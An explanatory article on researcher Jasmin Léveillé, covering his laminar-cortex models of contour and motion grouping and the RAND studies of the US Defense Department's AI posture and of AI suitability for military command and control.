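# Jasmin Léveillé: From Neural Models of Vision to RAND's Studies of Military AI

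## Who is Jasmin Léveillé, and what did the neural models of vision explain?

Jasmin Léveillé is a researcher who developed computer models of the brain's visual cortex at Boston University and co-wrote studies of artificial intelligence (AI) for the US military at the policy research organization RAND. The main works on vision are two papers with the neuroscientists Stephen Grossberg and Massimiliano Versace on how nerve cells join fragments of an image into objects. The RAND work includes a 2019 study of the US Defense Department's readiness for AI and a 2021 study of AI for command and control, the work by which commanders plan and direct forces.

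### Career

Most public information about Léveillé's career comes from bylines. In June 2007 Léveillé was a member of Boston University's Department of Cognitive and Neural Systems and third author of *KInNeSS* (Versace, Ames and colleagues, 2007), a technical report presenting open-source software for simulating nerve cells. The two vision papers followed. *Running as fast as it can* (Léveillé, Versace and Grossberg, 2010) modeled how cells complete a broken contour. *How do object reference frames and motion vector decomposition emerge* (Grossberg, Léveillé and Versace, 2011) modeled how people see one motion inside another, with partial funding from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In July 2011 Léveillé was still at Boston University and was second author of *MoNETA* (Gorchetchnikov, Leveille and colleagues, 2011), an abstract describing an artificial agent tested in a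 virtual copy of a water maze for rats.

The next dated work is the 2019 RAND study. RAND's publications page for another researcher, Li Ang Zhang, also lists Léveillé as third of eight authors on a 2020 report about training automated target recognition systems. None of these documents gives a degree, a job title or a date for the move to RAND, or any information about the years between 2011 and 2019.

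RAND is a nonprofit that describes its clients as government agencies, foundations and private firms. Its divisions include Project AIR FORCE and others for the Army, homeland security and national security. Through them it operates several federally funded research and development centers, which private organizations run under long-term contracts with the US government. According to *RAND (Santa Monica CA)*, an entry on a US government website, RAND's publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions or policies of its research sponsors.

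That disclaimer separates a report from its sponsor but does not tie it to any one author. A client typically frames the question, a team divides the work, and the final text gives conclusions the whole team could accept. When a cover lists eight names, readers can't tell from the byline who drafted a given recommendation or who argued against it. The vision papers raise the same problem to a lesser degree, because Grossberg had been developing the theory behind them for some thirty years before Léveillé co-authored one.

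### Two kinds of neural network

The term "neural network" means different things in the two halves of Léveillé's career. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a system learns a task from data or simulated experience instead of following explicit instructions. Many such systems are artificial neural networks, which are large sets of simple, connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are good enough. For an engineer who trains a network to find vehicles in photographs, it matters whether the network finds them, but it hardly matters whether its units resemble brain cells.

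A model of the brain is judged by how well it explains the brain, and skill at recognizing objects is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Léveillé and colleagues took the length of their network's connections from measurements of animal tissue and chose the remaining values by hand, without training the network on images. They then checked whether the simulated cells fired as real cells do in a cat or a monkey.

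### How layered cells complete a contour

When four black discs sit at the corners of an imaginary square, each missing the quarter that falls inside it, most viewers see a bright square with sharp edges, even where the page is blank. These edges, called illusory contours, are an example of perceptual grouping, the joining of separate visual fragments into one contour or object.

If a circuit that extends lines across gaps could extend a single fragment, every dot in an image would produce lines in all directions. The circuit must therefore fill in lines only inward, between two aligned fragments. Grossberg's group named this rule the bipole property and had built it into models since the mid-1980s.

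In *How Does the Cerebral Cortex Work?*, Grossberg (2003) located the mechanism in laminar circuits, the connections within and between the six main layers of cells in the cerebral cortex. Signals from the eye arrive mainly in layer 4. Above it is layer 2/3 (the model treats the two as one), where long horizontal connections run between cells. Grossberg proposed that these connections do the grouping. Deeper layers send signals back up to layer 4 and bring in the effects of attention. This family of models is called LAMINART, and the versions that dealt with grouping described each cell by its average firing rate. The 2010 paper rebuilt the layer 2/3 part as a spiking model, in which cells send brief pulses at particular times.

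The simulated cortex is a row of 51 positions, each representing about a millimeter of tissue. Where the image contains an edge, a current enters the layer 4 cell at that position. That cell excites one pyramidal cell (the cortex's main excitatory type) directly above it in layer 2/3. The pyramidal cells also excite one another sideways, up to three positions away, and the same sideways signals excite two inhibitory cells at each position. The Left inhibitory cell receives input only from pyramidal cells to its left, and the Right one only from those to its right. The two inhibit each other and the pyramidal cell at their position.

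Suppose there is an edge to the left of an empty position and nothing to the right. The pyramidal cell at that position receives some excitation from the left, but its Left inhibitory cell inhibits it through much stronger connections, so it does not fire. Adding an edge on the right roughly doubles the excitation but not the inhibition, because the Left and Right inhibitory cells suppress each other and their combined output stays near that of one cell acting alone. The pyramidal cell then fires, and the contour crosses the gap. Léveillé and colleagues call the first case "one against one" and the second "two against one".

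The three-position reach limits how wide a gap can be and still close. In a gap of five positions, only the middle cell is within reach of both edges, so completion has to begin there. A gap of seven has no such cell, and in the simulations a contour with a gap that wide failed to close.

For the body of a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell, the equation is

C dS/dt = f(S) + q(D − S) − (S − E)(L + R)

Here S is the voltage of the cell body, t is time, and C is the capacitance, which sets how quickly the voltage responds to current. D is the voltage of the dendrite, the branch that collects excitation from layer 4 and from neighboring pyramidal cells, and q measures how easily current flows from dendrite to body. L and R are the momentary strengths of inhibition from the Left and Right cells. E, at −60 millivolts, is the voltage toward which that inhibition pulls the cell. The term f(S) comes from the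 equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe the nerve impulse:

f(S) = −gₗ(S − Eₗ) − gₖn⁴(S − Eₖ) + gₙₐm³h(Eₙₐ − S)

The three parts are a leak that returns the cell to rest, a potassium current that ends each pulse, and a sodium current that starts it. Each g is the maximum conductance of its current, and each E with a subscript is the voltage at which that current stops flowing. The letters n, m and h stand for gates that open and close as the voltage changes.

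### What the pulses add

A rate model can skip most of this by giving each cell a single number and a threshold below which the cell counts as silent. The bipole property is harder to get with pulses. A pulse takes about 3 milliseconds to cross each position, so signals from different distances arrive at different times, and two pulses that coincide may both have come from the same side.

To get around this, the model sends excitation to the dendrite, which smooths irregular pulses into a steady input. It sends inhibition directly to the cell body, where it takes effect sooner and stops activity from spreading outward past the end of a line. The model needs no separate threshold because Hodgkin–Huxley cells with these settings don't fire in response to weak input.

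The model predicts, in milliseconds, how much longer cells take to respond and synchronize along an illusory contour than along a real one. For a real line, one sweep of signals up through layer 4 is enough to activate every cell along it. Cells in the middle of an illusory contour activate only after sideways signals reach them, and their first pulse came more than 50 milliseconds later than in a real contour at every input strength Léveillé and colleagues tried. The researchers also scrambled the cells' timing with a random pattern for 100 milliseconds and then switched to a contour. Along a real contour, the cells' bursts synchronized within the next 100 milliseconds. Along an illusory one, this took around 300 milliseconds longer.

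The shared rhythm was between 20 and 40 cycles a second, in what neuroscientists call the gamma range. A well-known hypothesis holds that such synchrony binds features into one object. In this model, the connections bind the cells, and synchrony is a by-product. The two accounts disagree about how the brain works, but the disagreement did not come from using spikes alone, since earlier rate models in the family could synchronize too.

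### How well the simulations fit

The comparisons use published recordings from monkeys, cats and tree shrews. In the clearest test of the bipole property, the model reproduces three results that Crook and colleagues recorded in cats in 2002. A single bar beside a cell's receptive field, the part of the scene the cell responds to, produced almost no firing. The same bar nearly doubled the cell's response when a second bar lay inside the field. That increase disappeared when the experimenters chemically silenced the neighboring site.

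The spiking model also reproduces a reversal that Polat and colleagues found in cats in 1998, where flanking bars strengthened the response to a faint target and weakened the response to a bright one. An earlier model from Grossberg's group needed feedback from a second visual area, V2, to produce this result, while the spiking model needs only layer 2/3 of the first area, V1. This explanation is simpler, but it does not show that real brains produce the reversal without that feedback. In tree shrews, longer bars raised a cell's firing. The simulated cells also fired more for longer bars at low contrast, but their firing leveled off at high contrast.

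The paper's abstract describes the simulations as quantitative, but its conclusion reports "good qualitative and sometimes quantitative agreement", which seems the fairer description. Léveillé and colleagues repeated three of the comparisons under nine parameter settings, but these changed two connection strengths by less than 3 percent, too narrow a range to establish that the circuit is robust. All the recordings predate the model, so it explained results that were already known. A single row of positions also has no corners, curves or crossing lines, where most visual ambiguity arises.

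The best-known objection to this family of models is that the visual system responds too quickly for signals to circulate within a layer. Cells high in the monkey's visual system respond selectively to faces within 80 to 100 milliseconds, which leaves about 10 milliseconds for each stage. Simon Thorpe, Rufin VanRullen and others concluded that a single forward sweep, with perhaps one pulse per cell, must carry the essential information. VanRullen's group built a contour model on that principle in 2001.

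Léveillé and colleagues accept that the sweep can account for real contours but argue that it isn't enough for illusory ones. They cite experiments from other laboratories in which people took 75 to 200 milliseconds to complete a contour, and 255 to 450 milliseconds for the widest gaps in one study. VanRullen's model predicts nearly equal times for real and illusory contours, so these results favor the laminar account. But feedback from higher areas would also be slow, and reaction times cannot distinguish it from sideways signals in layer 2/3. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* reports more recent recordings across the layers of monkey V1. When that work began, it was still unsettled how much forward, sideways and feedback circuits each contributed to a related ability, signaling which side of an edge belongs to an object.

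### A dot on a rolling wheel

The 2011 paper extends grouping to motion. When a wheel with a light on its rim rolls through a dark room, an observer sees the light trace a series of arches, called a cycloid. With a second light at the hub, the rim light instead seems to circle the hub while the pair travels sideways. Karl Duncker described this in 1929, and Gunnar Johansson later explained such effects as vector decomposition, in which the visual system subtracts the parts' shared motion from the motion of each.

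The arithmetic is short. For a wheel of radius a that has turned through an angle φ, a light at distance b from the hub has the position

x = aφ − b sin φ, y = a − b cos φ

At the hub, b is 0 and the light moves right at a constant speed a (per unit of angle). On the rim, b equals a. A quarter turn after touching the ground, the rim light is level with the hub and behind it, moving diagonally, with speed a to the right and speed a upward. Subtracting the shared rightward motion leaves only the upward part, which is how a point circling the hub would move at that moment.

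Grossberg and colleagues get a result similar to this subtraction from inhibition between two populations of cells, though no cell in the model carries out the subtraction. The display is flat, but one population represents a nearer depth and a coarser scale, and the other represents a farther depth and a finer scale.

The brain's form pathway first groups the two lights into one elongated shape at the near depth, joined by an illusory contour, and leaves them as separate dots at the far depth. These outlines then select among the motion signals that reach a region called MT, so that near cells represent the motion of the whole shape and far cells that of each dot. Because the hub light always moves right, evidence for rightward motion builds up there first and spreads along the illusory contour to the rim light.

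In the last step, near cells in another region, MST, inhibit far cells tuned to the same or similar directions. When the rim light is moving diagonally, activity among the far cells peaks at up-and-right. The near cells inhibit the rightward far cells most, the up-and-right cells a little less, and the straight-up cells less still, so the peak moves toward upward. Grossberg and colleagues call this a peak shift. Over a full turn, the shifted peaks trace something like a circle.

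They scored the result from −1, for a wheel turning backward, to 1, for a perfect wheel. The two-light display always scored higher than the single light, as it should. The score fell, though, as near outlines suppressed more of the far ones. The score compares only directions, so it does not test whether the simulated light circles at the right speed.

In a related display, two dots move at right angles toward a common corner. Strict subtraction would change each dot's apparent direction by 45 degrees. The simulated change was smaller, as was the change of 30 to 40 degrees that people reported to Hans Wallach and colleagues in 1985. This supports the model, although the size of the shift depends on the strength of the inhibition, which the modelers were free to set.

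A drawing algorithm, rather than simulated V2 cells, produced the outlines that group the lights, so the paper shows what the motion circuit could do if the form pathway delivered the right shapes on time. The model's cells also use firing rates rather than spikes. Grossberg and colleagues cite the 2010 spiking paper as reason to expect the same architecture to work with spikes, but they did not test that here.

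Grossberg and colleagues say that their model would need refinement to explain a classic illusion in which a stationary dot appears to drift in the opposite direction to a rectangle moving around it. The reason may be that a stationary dot produces no peak in the far cells for the peak shift to move.

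## What did RAND's 2019 study find about the US Defense Department's readiness for AI?

In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) examined how well the US Defense Department was organized, staffed and equipped to adopt AI, which they called its AI posture. Léveillé is eighth of the 24 authors listed. The team concluded that the department was "significantly challenged" on every dimension they considered, and that nobody yet had test methods good enough to ensure the safety of AI where failure could kill people.

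### Origin and method

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, an annual defense policy law, required the Defense Department's senior AI official to study the technology and the department's competitiveness in it. In December 2018, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research and development center, for an independent assessment. Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the department had set up that summer to coordinate its AI work. The JAIC was both the study's sponsor and one of its main subjects.

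Congressional staffers told the team in January 2019 that they wanted a study of the department itself, with some "myth busting" about the technology, rather than the comparison with rival countries that the law's wording seemed to call for. The team left out ethics because an advisory board was already drafting principles. It therefore examined whether the department could build or buy AI, test it, put it into service and maintain it "at scale", meaning beyond demonstrations and pilot projects.

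Most of the evidence came from interviews of about an hour each. The team held 59 in the Defense Department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine at universities. The industry group included hospitals and investment banks as well as technology and defense firms. Hospitals interested the team because they, like the department, depended on a patchwork of computer systems from different contractors. The researchers took notes instead of recording so that people would speak freely, then coded the notes by topic. They compared the results with published research and with six historical case studies, including the department's adoption of drones and its earlier AI programs. They also reviewed the department's AI spending, but that part of the study is not public.

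### Three kinds of military AI

In 2019 most of the excitement about AI concerned deep learning, in which networks with many layers learn from large sets of labeled examples. It had greatly improved image and speech recognition. Programs that combined it with trial-and-error learning had beaten champions at Go and StarCraft II, though Tarraf and colleagues doubted how much of that success would carry over to real life.

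RAND's researchers sorted military uses of AI by four factors: how much the operator controls the environment, how much data and computing power is available, how fast the system must respond, and how much harm a failure would do. These factors tend to vary together, so the researchers grouped the uses into three rough categories.

| Category | Examples | Expected use at scale, counting from 2019 |
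|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Managing health records, personnel or finances | Within 5 years |
| Mission-support AI | Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone video | 5 to 10 years |
| Operational AI | Patriot air defense, Aegis ship defense | More than 10 years |

Patriot and Aegis were already in service, but the forecast concerned new systems that used the recent advances. It assumed that the department would start investing in all three categories at once; individual systems could arrive sooner.

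The four factors explain this order. An office that manages health records can buy something close to a commercial product, run it with ample computing power and correct its mistakes later. On a battlefield, an AI system may have few examples to learn from, no connection to a data center for retraining, and an enemy trying to fool it.

Commercial developers also aim for different kinds of accuracy. Two common measures are:

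precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all real targets

Suppose a set of satellite images contains 20 missile launchers, and a program flags 10 objects, all of them launchers. Its precision is 100 percent, but its recall is 50 percent. That may be fine for a commercial image search, where the user wants good results but doesn't need all of them. But a military analyst would rather look through some false alarms than miss 10 launchers.

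### Six dimensions of posture

The six dimensions were organization, advancement, adoption, innovation, data and talent. Under organization, the main problem was that the JAIC's powers did not match its job. The department's strategy made the JAIC the focal point for AI, and other offices had to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. But the JAIC could not direct those offices' spending or stop a project that did not fit the strategy, so in effect it could only keep a list of projects. The strategy also lacked baselines (measurements of the starting point) and metrics, so nobody could tell how much progress it was producing. The armed services had the same trouble on a smaller scale. A brigadier general led the Army's AI task force, while a captain co-led the Air Force's team.

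The team had planned to treat advancement (research and prototypes) separately from adoption (buying and using the results). It merged the two after learning that developers train an AI system, put it to use, see where it fails and train it again, perhaps every few days or hours. The department had designed its purchasing process for hardware, and one interviewee said even "rapid" acquisition could take two years. Researchers at different military laboratories heard about one another's work mainly through personal contacts.

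Innovation suffered from short research grants, and from contracts so slow and complicated that start-ups struggled with them.

The study found that the department's data was hard to obtain and interpret. Getting access to a data set could take most of a year, and working out what it meant could take another six months. An Army database might list a number of tanks with no explanation of whether that meant working tanks, tanks assigned to a unit or every tank on the site. Leaders saw different figures for the same fact in successive briefings and stopped trusting any of them. Project Maven and a JAIC project on predicting equipment repairs ran into such problems.

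The department had no job category for AI specialists, so it could not count the ones it had. Interviewees believed that technical careers in the military offered limited chances of promotion.

### What testing could and could not show

The department calls its checks "verification, validation, testing and evaluation". Verification and validation give designers grounds to trust a design. Testing and evaluation let managers judge whether a system meets its requirements, and give its users a reason to trust it. Tarraf and colleagues judged that the methods available for AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, especially in safety-critical systems. They added that this was a problem for the whole field, not just the military.

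Engineers checked safety-critical control systems mainly through formal analysis or extensive simulation. In formal analysis, they prove mathematically that a system has some property. This gives strong assurance, but it rarely worked for large systems. Simulation could show how a system behaved in the situations engineers had thought to simulate, but little theory justified confidence about any others. Both methods also use models that leave out parts of the real world, and something left out can cause a system to fail.

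Machine learning made verification harder. A trained system's behavior depends on its data as well as its code, so engineers need to check both, and it wasn't clear what verifying a data set would involve. The team thought some interviewees were wrong to assume that ordinary software checks would be enough, since those checks cover only a small part of the problem. Two interviewees pointed out that engineers must also repeat the tests whenever they retrain a system. If they retrain it every few days, a test that takes months will finish long after the tested version has been replaced.

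An enemy can also alter an input so that a system misreads it. All eight government interviewees who discussed such attacks considered them serious and knew of no clear technical solution. One worried more about attackers who confuse a system so that neither side can predict what it will do than about those who control it precisely.

Several people in industry suggested monitoring AI systems during use as a practical substitute for verification. Tarraf and colleagues replied that this works only if someone can detect a fault early enough and take the system offline, and if the consequences are manageable. A bank may be able to suspend a faulty trading program, but a crew defending a ship against missiles may not have that option.

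Many interviewees shared this pessimism, and the lack of reliable methods came up in 16 of the government interviews. One interviewee guessed that the big technology companies had better methods that they kept private, but people in industry also called the problem unsolved. Another interviewee wanted the department to take more risks with AI whose safety it could not guarantee, but the other technical interviewees strongly opposed this.

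The team recommended that the department work with industry and universities to advance the science and practice of testing, with the JAIC as coordinator. Ideally the theory would come first, but organizations were already using AI, so the department also needed interim guidelines. The team also recommended giving every funded AI project a testing budget, so that developers would think about testing from the start. Tarraf and colleagues wanted the department to invest immediately and expect results later, and they did not advise it to hold off on operational AI. Neither recommendation set a level of evidence that a system must meet before anyone uses it, so officials would have to decide that themselves.

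### Authority, plans and data

The first of the eleven recommendations was to match the JAIC's authority and resources to its mission, and the team described two ways to do it. The department could give the JAIC power over the services' AI budgets and staff. This would probably need help from Congress, which had recently returned purchasing authority to the services. Alternatively, each service could have a strong central AI office, with a council under the JAIC's director to connect them. Either way, the director should appear at least once a year before the deputy secretary's management forum, where someone had the power to enforce a decision.

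Tarraf and colleagues recommended that the JAIC and the services' AI offices each write a five-year plan with baselines and metrics. They suggested that the JAIC start with enterprise AI, which was less exciting than weapons but more likely to succeed, and would force the department to sort out its data and infrastructure. They also advised the JAIC to review all the department's AI investments once or twice a year.

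RAND recommended that the department collect and share more data, and that its chief data officer consider releasing some data sets to outside researchers. It also called for closer contact between developers and users, and for careers that let specialists move in and out of government.

### How well the evidence supports the verdict

Some of the findings hardly depend on interviews. For example, anyone could check the published strategy for metrics. People who face everyday obstacles, such as waiting months for data, are good witnesses to them, particularly when officials in different offices describe the same ones.

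The overall verdict is harder to check because the team had no numerical scale and no threshold for calling a posture "significantly challenged". A repeat of the study therefore couldn't easily show whether the department had improved. The team found much the same fault in the department's strategy. Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that availability partly determined whom they interviewed, that they had wanted more people from industry, and that they had left out the intelligence agencies and national laboratories. They also assumed that the department should adopt AI widely, so the study cannot show whether it should.

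The case for a strong JAIC seems to be the weakest part of the study. It relied heavily on examples from companies, where a chief executive can order a change. The team conceded that the department is more like a conglomerate, with services that have long been independent. The JAIC also paid for the study, which recommended giving it more power. Outside and internal reviewers read the draft, and the advice may well have been right, but it needed other support.

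In a later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) repeated the verdict more bluntly, calling the department "poorly positioned" to use AI at scale.

### What replaced the JAIC

The department soon changed the JAIC's place in the hierarchy twice. The history in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) begins with the JAIC under the department's chief information officer. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported directly to the deputy secretary and so had better access to the department's leadership than the JAIC had. Its duties included leading AI strategy and removing barriers to adoption, but a 2022 memo listing them did not include control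 over the services' AI budgets. The history does not refer to RAND's study, so any influence the study had on these changes is a guess.

In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025), Shanahan, by then retired, warned that troops would conclude AI was not a priority. Michael Horowitz, a former defense policy official, thought the move could succeed only if the services had already adopted enough AI to manage without a powerful central office. A defense official replied that the change would add no new layers of review.

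Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, went further in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) and said that the new arrangement had let the office work faster. The change has some logic, because RAND's team had complained that researchers and users of AI seldom talked to each other. *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, which the Defense Department issued under its new secondary name, the Department of War, puts the CDAO in one group with DARPA and other innovation offices. But the change goes against the RAND team's main advice on authority.

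In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Officials said its mission was the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that experts wanted the office to share more with the public, as the CDAO used to.

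The department has adopted AI faster than it has settled how to organize its AI work. The CDAO launched GenAI.mil, a website where all military, civilian and contract staff can use generative AI. Google's Gemini was available there first, and Grok and ChatGPT were added in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). RAND's team expected enterprise AI at scale at roughly this time. The Maven Smart System, a mission-support tool, was in wide use at senior levels by 2025. The department's plans for operational AI are also ahead of the ten-year mark. It has begun work with its Indo-Pacific Command on a network of AI agents, including some for targeting, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare.

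### Testing rules and testers since 2024

In its written guidance, the department has done much of what the study advised. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. The science of testing has advanced more slowly. The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging". The think tank CNAS (2025) advised testers to keep revising their metrics, because a good technical score may not mean good performance in the field.

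The larger change is that fewer people are available to apply the rules. RAND's team had wanted the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work, to help lead the effort on AI. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's authorized civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended.

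The reorganization also eliminated the directorate for emerging technologies, which had sponsored research on testing AI, including the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the remaining staff had more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. It identified a risk of faulty weapons reaching troops, not a confirmed case. The audit covered weapons in general, but the department itself says that testing AI takes unusual expertise.

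The office that oversees responsible AI was also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, citing another GAO audit, that the office had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. When GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, it recommended that each agency, including the Defense Department, require officials to record what they learn from buying AI. The department agreed with the recommendation.

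## How did RAND's 2021 study judge whether an AI system suits command and control?

The categories in the 2019 study were too broad to help an officer choose software for a particular job. In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked RAND's Project AIR FORCE where AI could help with command and control (C2). Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) responded with the two-volume *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, which presents a scoring method that compares a task's demands with an AI system's capabilities. Léveillé is the sixth of nine authors.

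The team concluded that C2 differs greatly from the games that had made AI famous, and that it above all requires robustness and assuredness. Robustness is the ability to give reasonable outputs, or to fail gradually, in unanticipated conditions. Assuredness is a human expert's ability to determine that a system operates as intended.

The Air Force plans its campaigns on a 72-hour cycle, but conditions in war can change faster than that. In the 1991 Gulf War, 20 to 40 percent of sorties changed between planning and flight. Staff replanned by hand, but Walsh and colleagues doubted this would work against an enemy of similar strength. AI might speed up replanning, but few people understood both the algorithms and the planning.

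The method has five steps. An analyst rates the task, rates the candidate AI systems and compares the two. The analyst then chooses measures of success for the systems that look promising, and finally builds and tests those systems.

### Games and military tasks

The team described tasks by ten problem characteristics, each rated from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). A higher number always means a harder task. Members of the team rated ten games and AI test environments, from tic-tac-toe to the video game StarCraft II. For ten C2 processes, such as nuclear retargeting and finding a lost aircrew, they interviewed officers who had done the job for at least two years. These are the average ratings:

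| Problem characteristic | What a high rating means | Games | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | Decisions are due in seconds or minutes | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Rate of environment change | Past experience soon goes out of date | 0 | 2.3 |
| Problem complexity | There are many possible situations and actions | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Reducibility | The task is hard to split into separate parts | 1.1 | 2.1 |
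| Data availability | Data for training and testing is scarce | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Environmental clutter | Noise or deception hides the signal | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Stochasticity of outcomes | Actions have unpredictable effects | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Clarity of goals | It is unclear what counts as success | 0 | 1.1 |
| Incomplete information | Much about the situation or enemy is unknown | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Operational risks and benefits | Lives or equipment are at stake | 0.1 | 2.8 |

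For the games, 30 percent of the ratings were above zero, compared with 93 percent for the C2 processes. The median game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics, and the median C2 process had 9. Games were faster than C2 processes and about as complex, but their rules never change, and a program can play against itself as often as its designers like. A team planning a rescue has only dozens of past cases to learn from and no simulator.

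This count treats a rating of 1 the same as a 4. If a characteristic has to score at least 2 to count, the figures become 28 and 70 percent, so the gap narrows but remains large. The choice of raters is a bigger worry, because only one officer rated each C2 process. Nobody knows whether a colleague would have agreed, and people may rate their own job as harder than outsiders would. The list of games also includes some very easy ones, whereas bridge had six of the characteristics, and poker and StarCraft II had five each.

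### What the experts thought mattered

The team described AI systems by eight solution capabilities, also rated from 0 to 4. It asked a panel of AI researchers to rate all 80 pairs of characteristic and capability on a nine-point scale, to find out which capabilities each kind of task needs. The panelists then saw one another's ratings, discussed them online and rated the pairs again. A pair counted as critical if its median rating fell in the top third of the scale.

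The two volumes disagree about the size of the panel. The first gives 50 people invited, while in the second Walsh and colleagues give 60 invited, of whom 49 took part in the first round, 38 in the discussion and 25 in the final ratings. (The first volume's breakdown by employer adds up to 49, so its 50 may be a count of participants.)

The panel judged 36 pairs critical. Robustness was critical for nine of the ten characteristics and assuredness for seven. Optimality, the ability to find the best possible answer, was critical only when the stakes were high. Several experts pointed out that "optimal" means little when the goals are vague, and that nobody can wait for a perfect answer when time is short. Between the first and last ratings, the number of pairs on which the experts disagreed fell from eight to three. Almost half the panel had left by then, which may explain some of the agreement.

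The team then rated ten AI systems, using published descriptions and interviews with RAND researchers familiar with the systems. Four were learning systems, including AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. The other six included search methods, an optimizer and a simple rule of thumb.

| Solution capability | Meaning | Characteristics it is critical for | Average, systems that learn | Average, other systems |
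|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | Copes with bigger problems without needing much more time or memory | 3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Data efficiency | Needs little training data | 4 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Soundness | Gives only valid answers | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Optimality | Finds the best answer | 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Robustness | Copes with unanticipated conditions | 9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Learning | Improves with training or experience | 6 | 3.0 | 0 |
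| Explainability | An expert can understand why it gave an answer | 4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Assuredness | An expert can determine that it works as intended | 7 | 0 | 3.3 |

These averages come from the individual ratings because the study's text gives the learning systems an average of −0.8 for explainability, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 0. The text also describes the two groups' robustness as "similar", although one average is more than twice the other.

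The four systems that learn were fast once trained, but they needed a lot of data and experts could not verify them. This is a trade-off, though the sample is small. Only one of the four, which recalls similar past cases, earned any points for explainability.

### Working out a score

The suitability score multiplies ratings and adds the results:

score = Σ (rating of characteristic × rating of capability)

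The sum covers only the 36 critical pairs. Walsh and colleagues demonstrated this calculation on chess, comparing AlphaZero with alpha-beta pruning, the search method central to the best chess programs for about fifty years. Alpha-beta searches possible future moves and stops exploring any line that a sensible opponent could exploit.

Chess has only three of the ten characteristics, so only three rows contribute:

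| Characteristic and its rating | Critical capabilities, in order | Alpha-beta | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo, 3 | Computational efficiency, soundness, robustness, assuredness | 3 × (3 + 4 + 2 + 4) = 39 | 3 × (3 + 4 + 0 + 0) = 21 |
| Problem complexity, 2 | Computational efficiency, data efficiency, robustness, learning, explainability, assuredness | 2 × (3 + 4 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 4) = 34 | 2 × (3 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 0) = 12 |
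| Reducibility, 3 | Assuredness | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | | 85 | 33 |

AlphaZero is the stronger player, yet it gets less than half the score. Walsh and colleagues noted this and explained that their method is meant for real-world AI, whereas AlphaZero had been demonstrated only in games. The method counts AlphaZero's strength under optimality, which matters only when something is at stake, and they had rated the stakes in chess at 0.

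They then raised the rating for stakes to 4, arguing that chess researchers treat winning as all-important. This added 64 points for alpha-beta and 28 for AlphaZero, bringing the totals to 149 and 61. High stakes call for soundness, robustness, explainability and assuredness as well as optimality, and alpha-beta does at least as well as AlphaZero on the first four. Giving AlphaZero full marks for optimality and alpha-beta only 1 barely changed the totals, which became 145 for alpha-beta and 65 for AlphaZero.

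The reply makes sense if the question is which program an officer could check before relying on it. But if all that matters is winning at chess, the method picks the wrong program, and higher stakes make the error worse. The score seems more useful for identifying questions to ask before a test than for predicting which system will do the job best, and the method does require testing after the scoring.

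### Planning a day of air attacks

The most useful example is the master air attack plan, which assigns aircraft and refueling tankers to a day's missions. Two shifts of planners normally work on it around the clock. The team compared an exact optimizer, which searches for the plan with the highest total value, with a "greedy" heuristic that schedules missions in order of priority until the aircraft run out. The optimizer scored 176 and the heuristic 199. The heuristic scored 24 points higher than the optimizer for computational efficiency and 8 higher for explainability, but 9 lower for optimality.

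The team then ran both on a test problem with 50 possible missions, 20 aircraft and four tankers. The heuristic took two seconds to find a plan within 17 percent of the best possible value. The optimizer found a better plan after ten minutes and came within 2 percent of the best possible value after ten hours. Its plan also refueled an average of 7.5 missions per tanker flight, compared with 2.6 for the heuristic.

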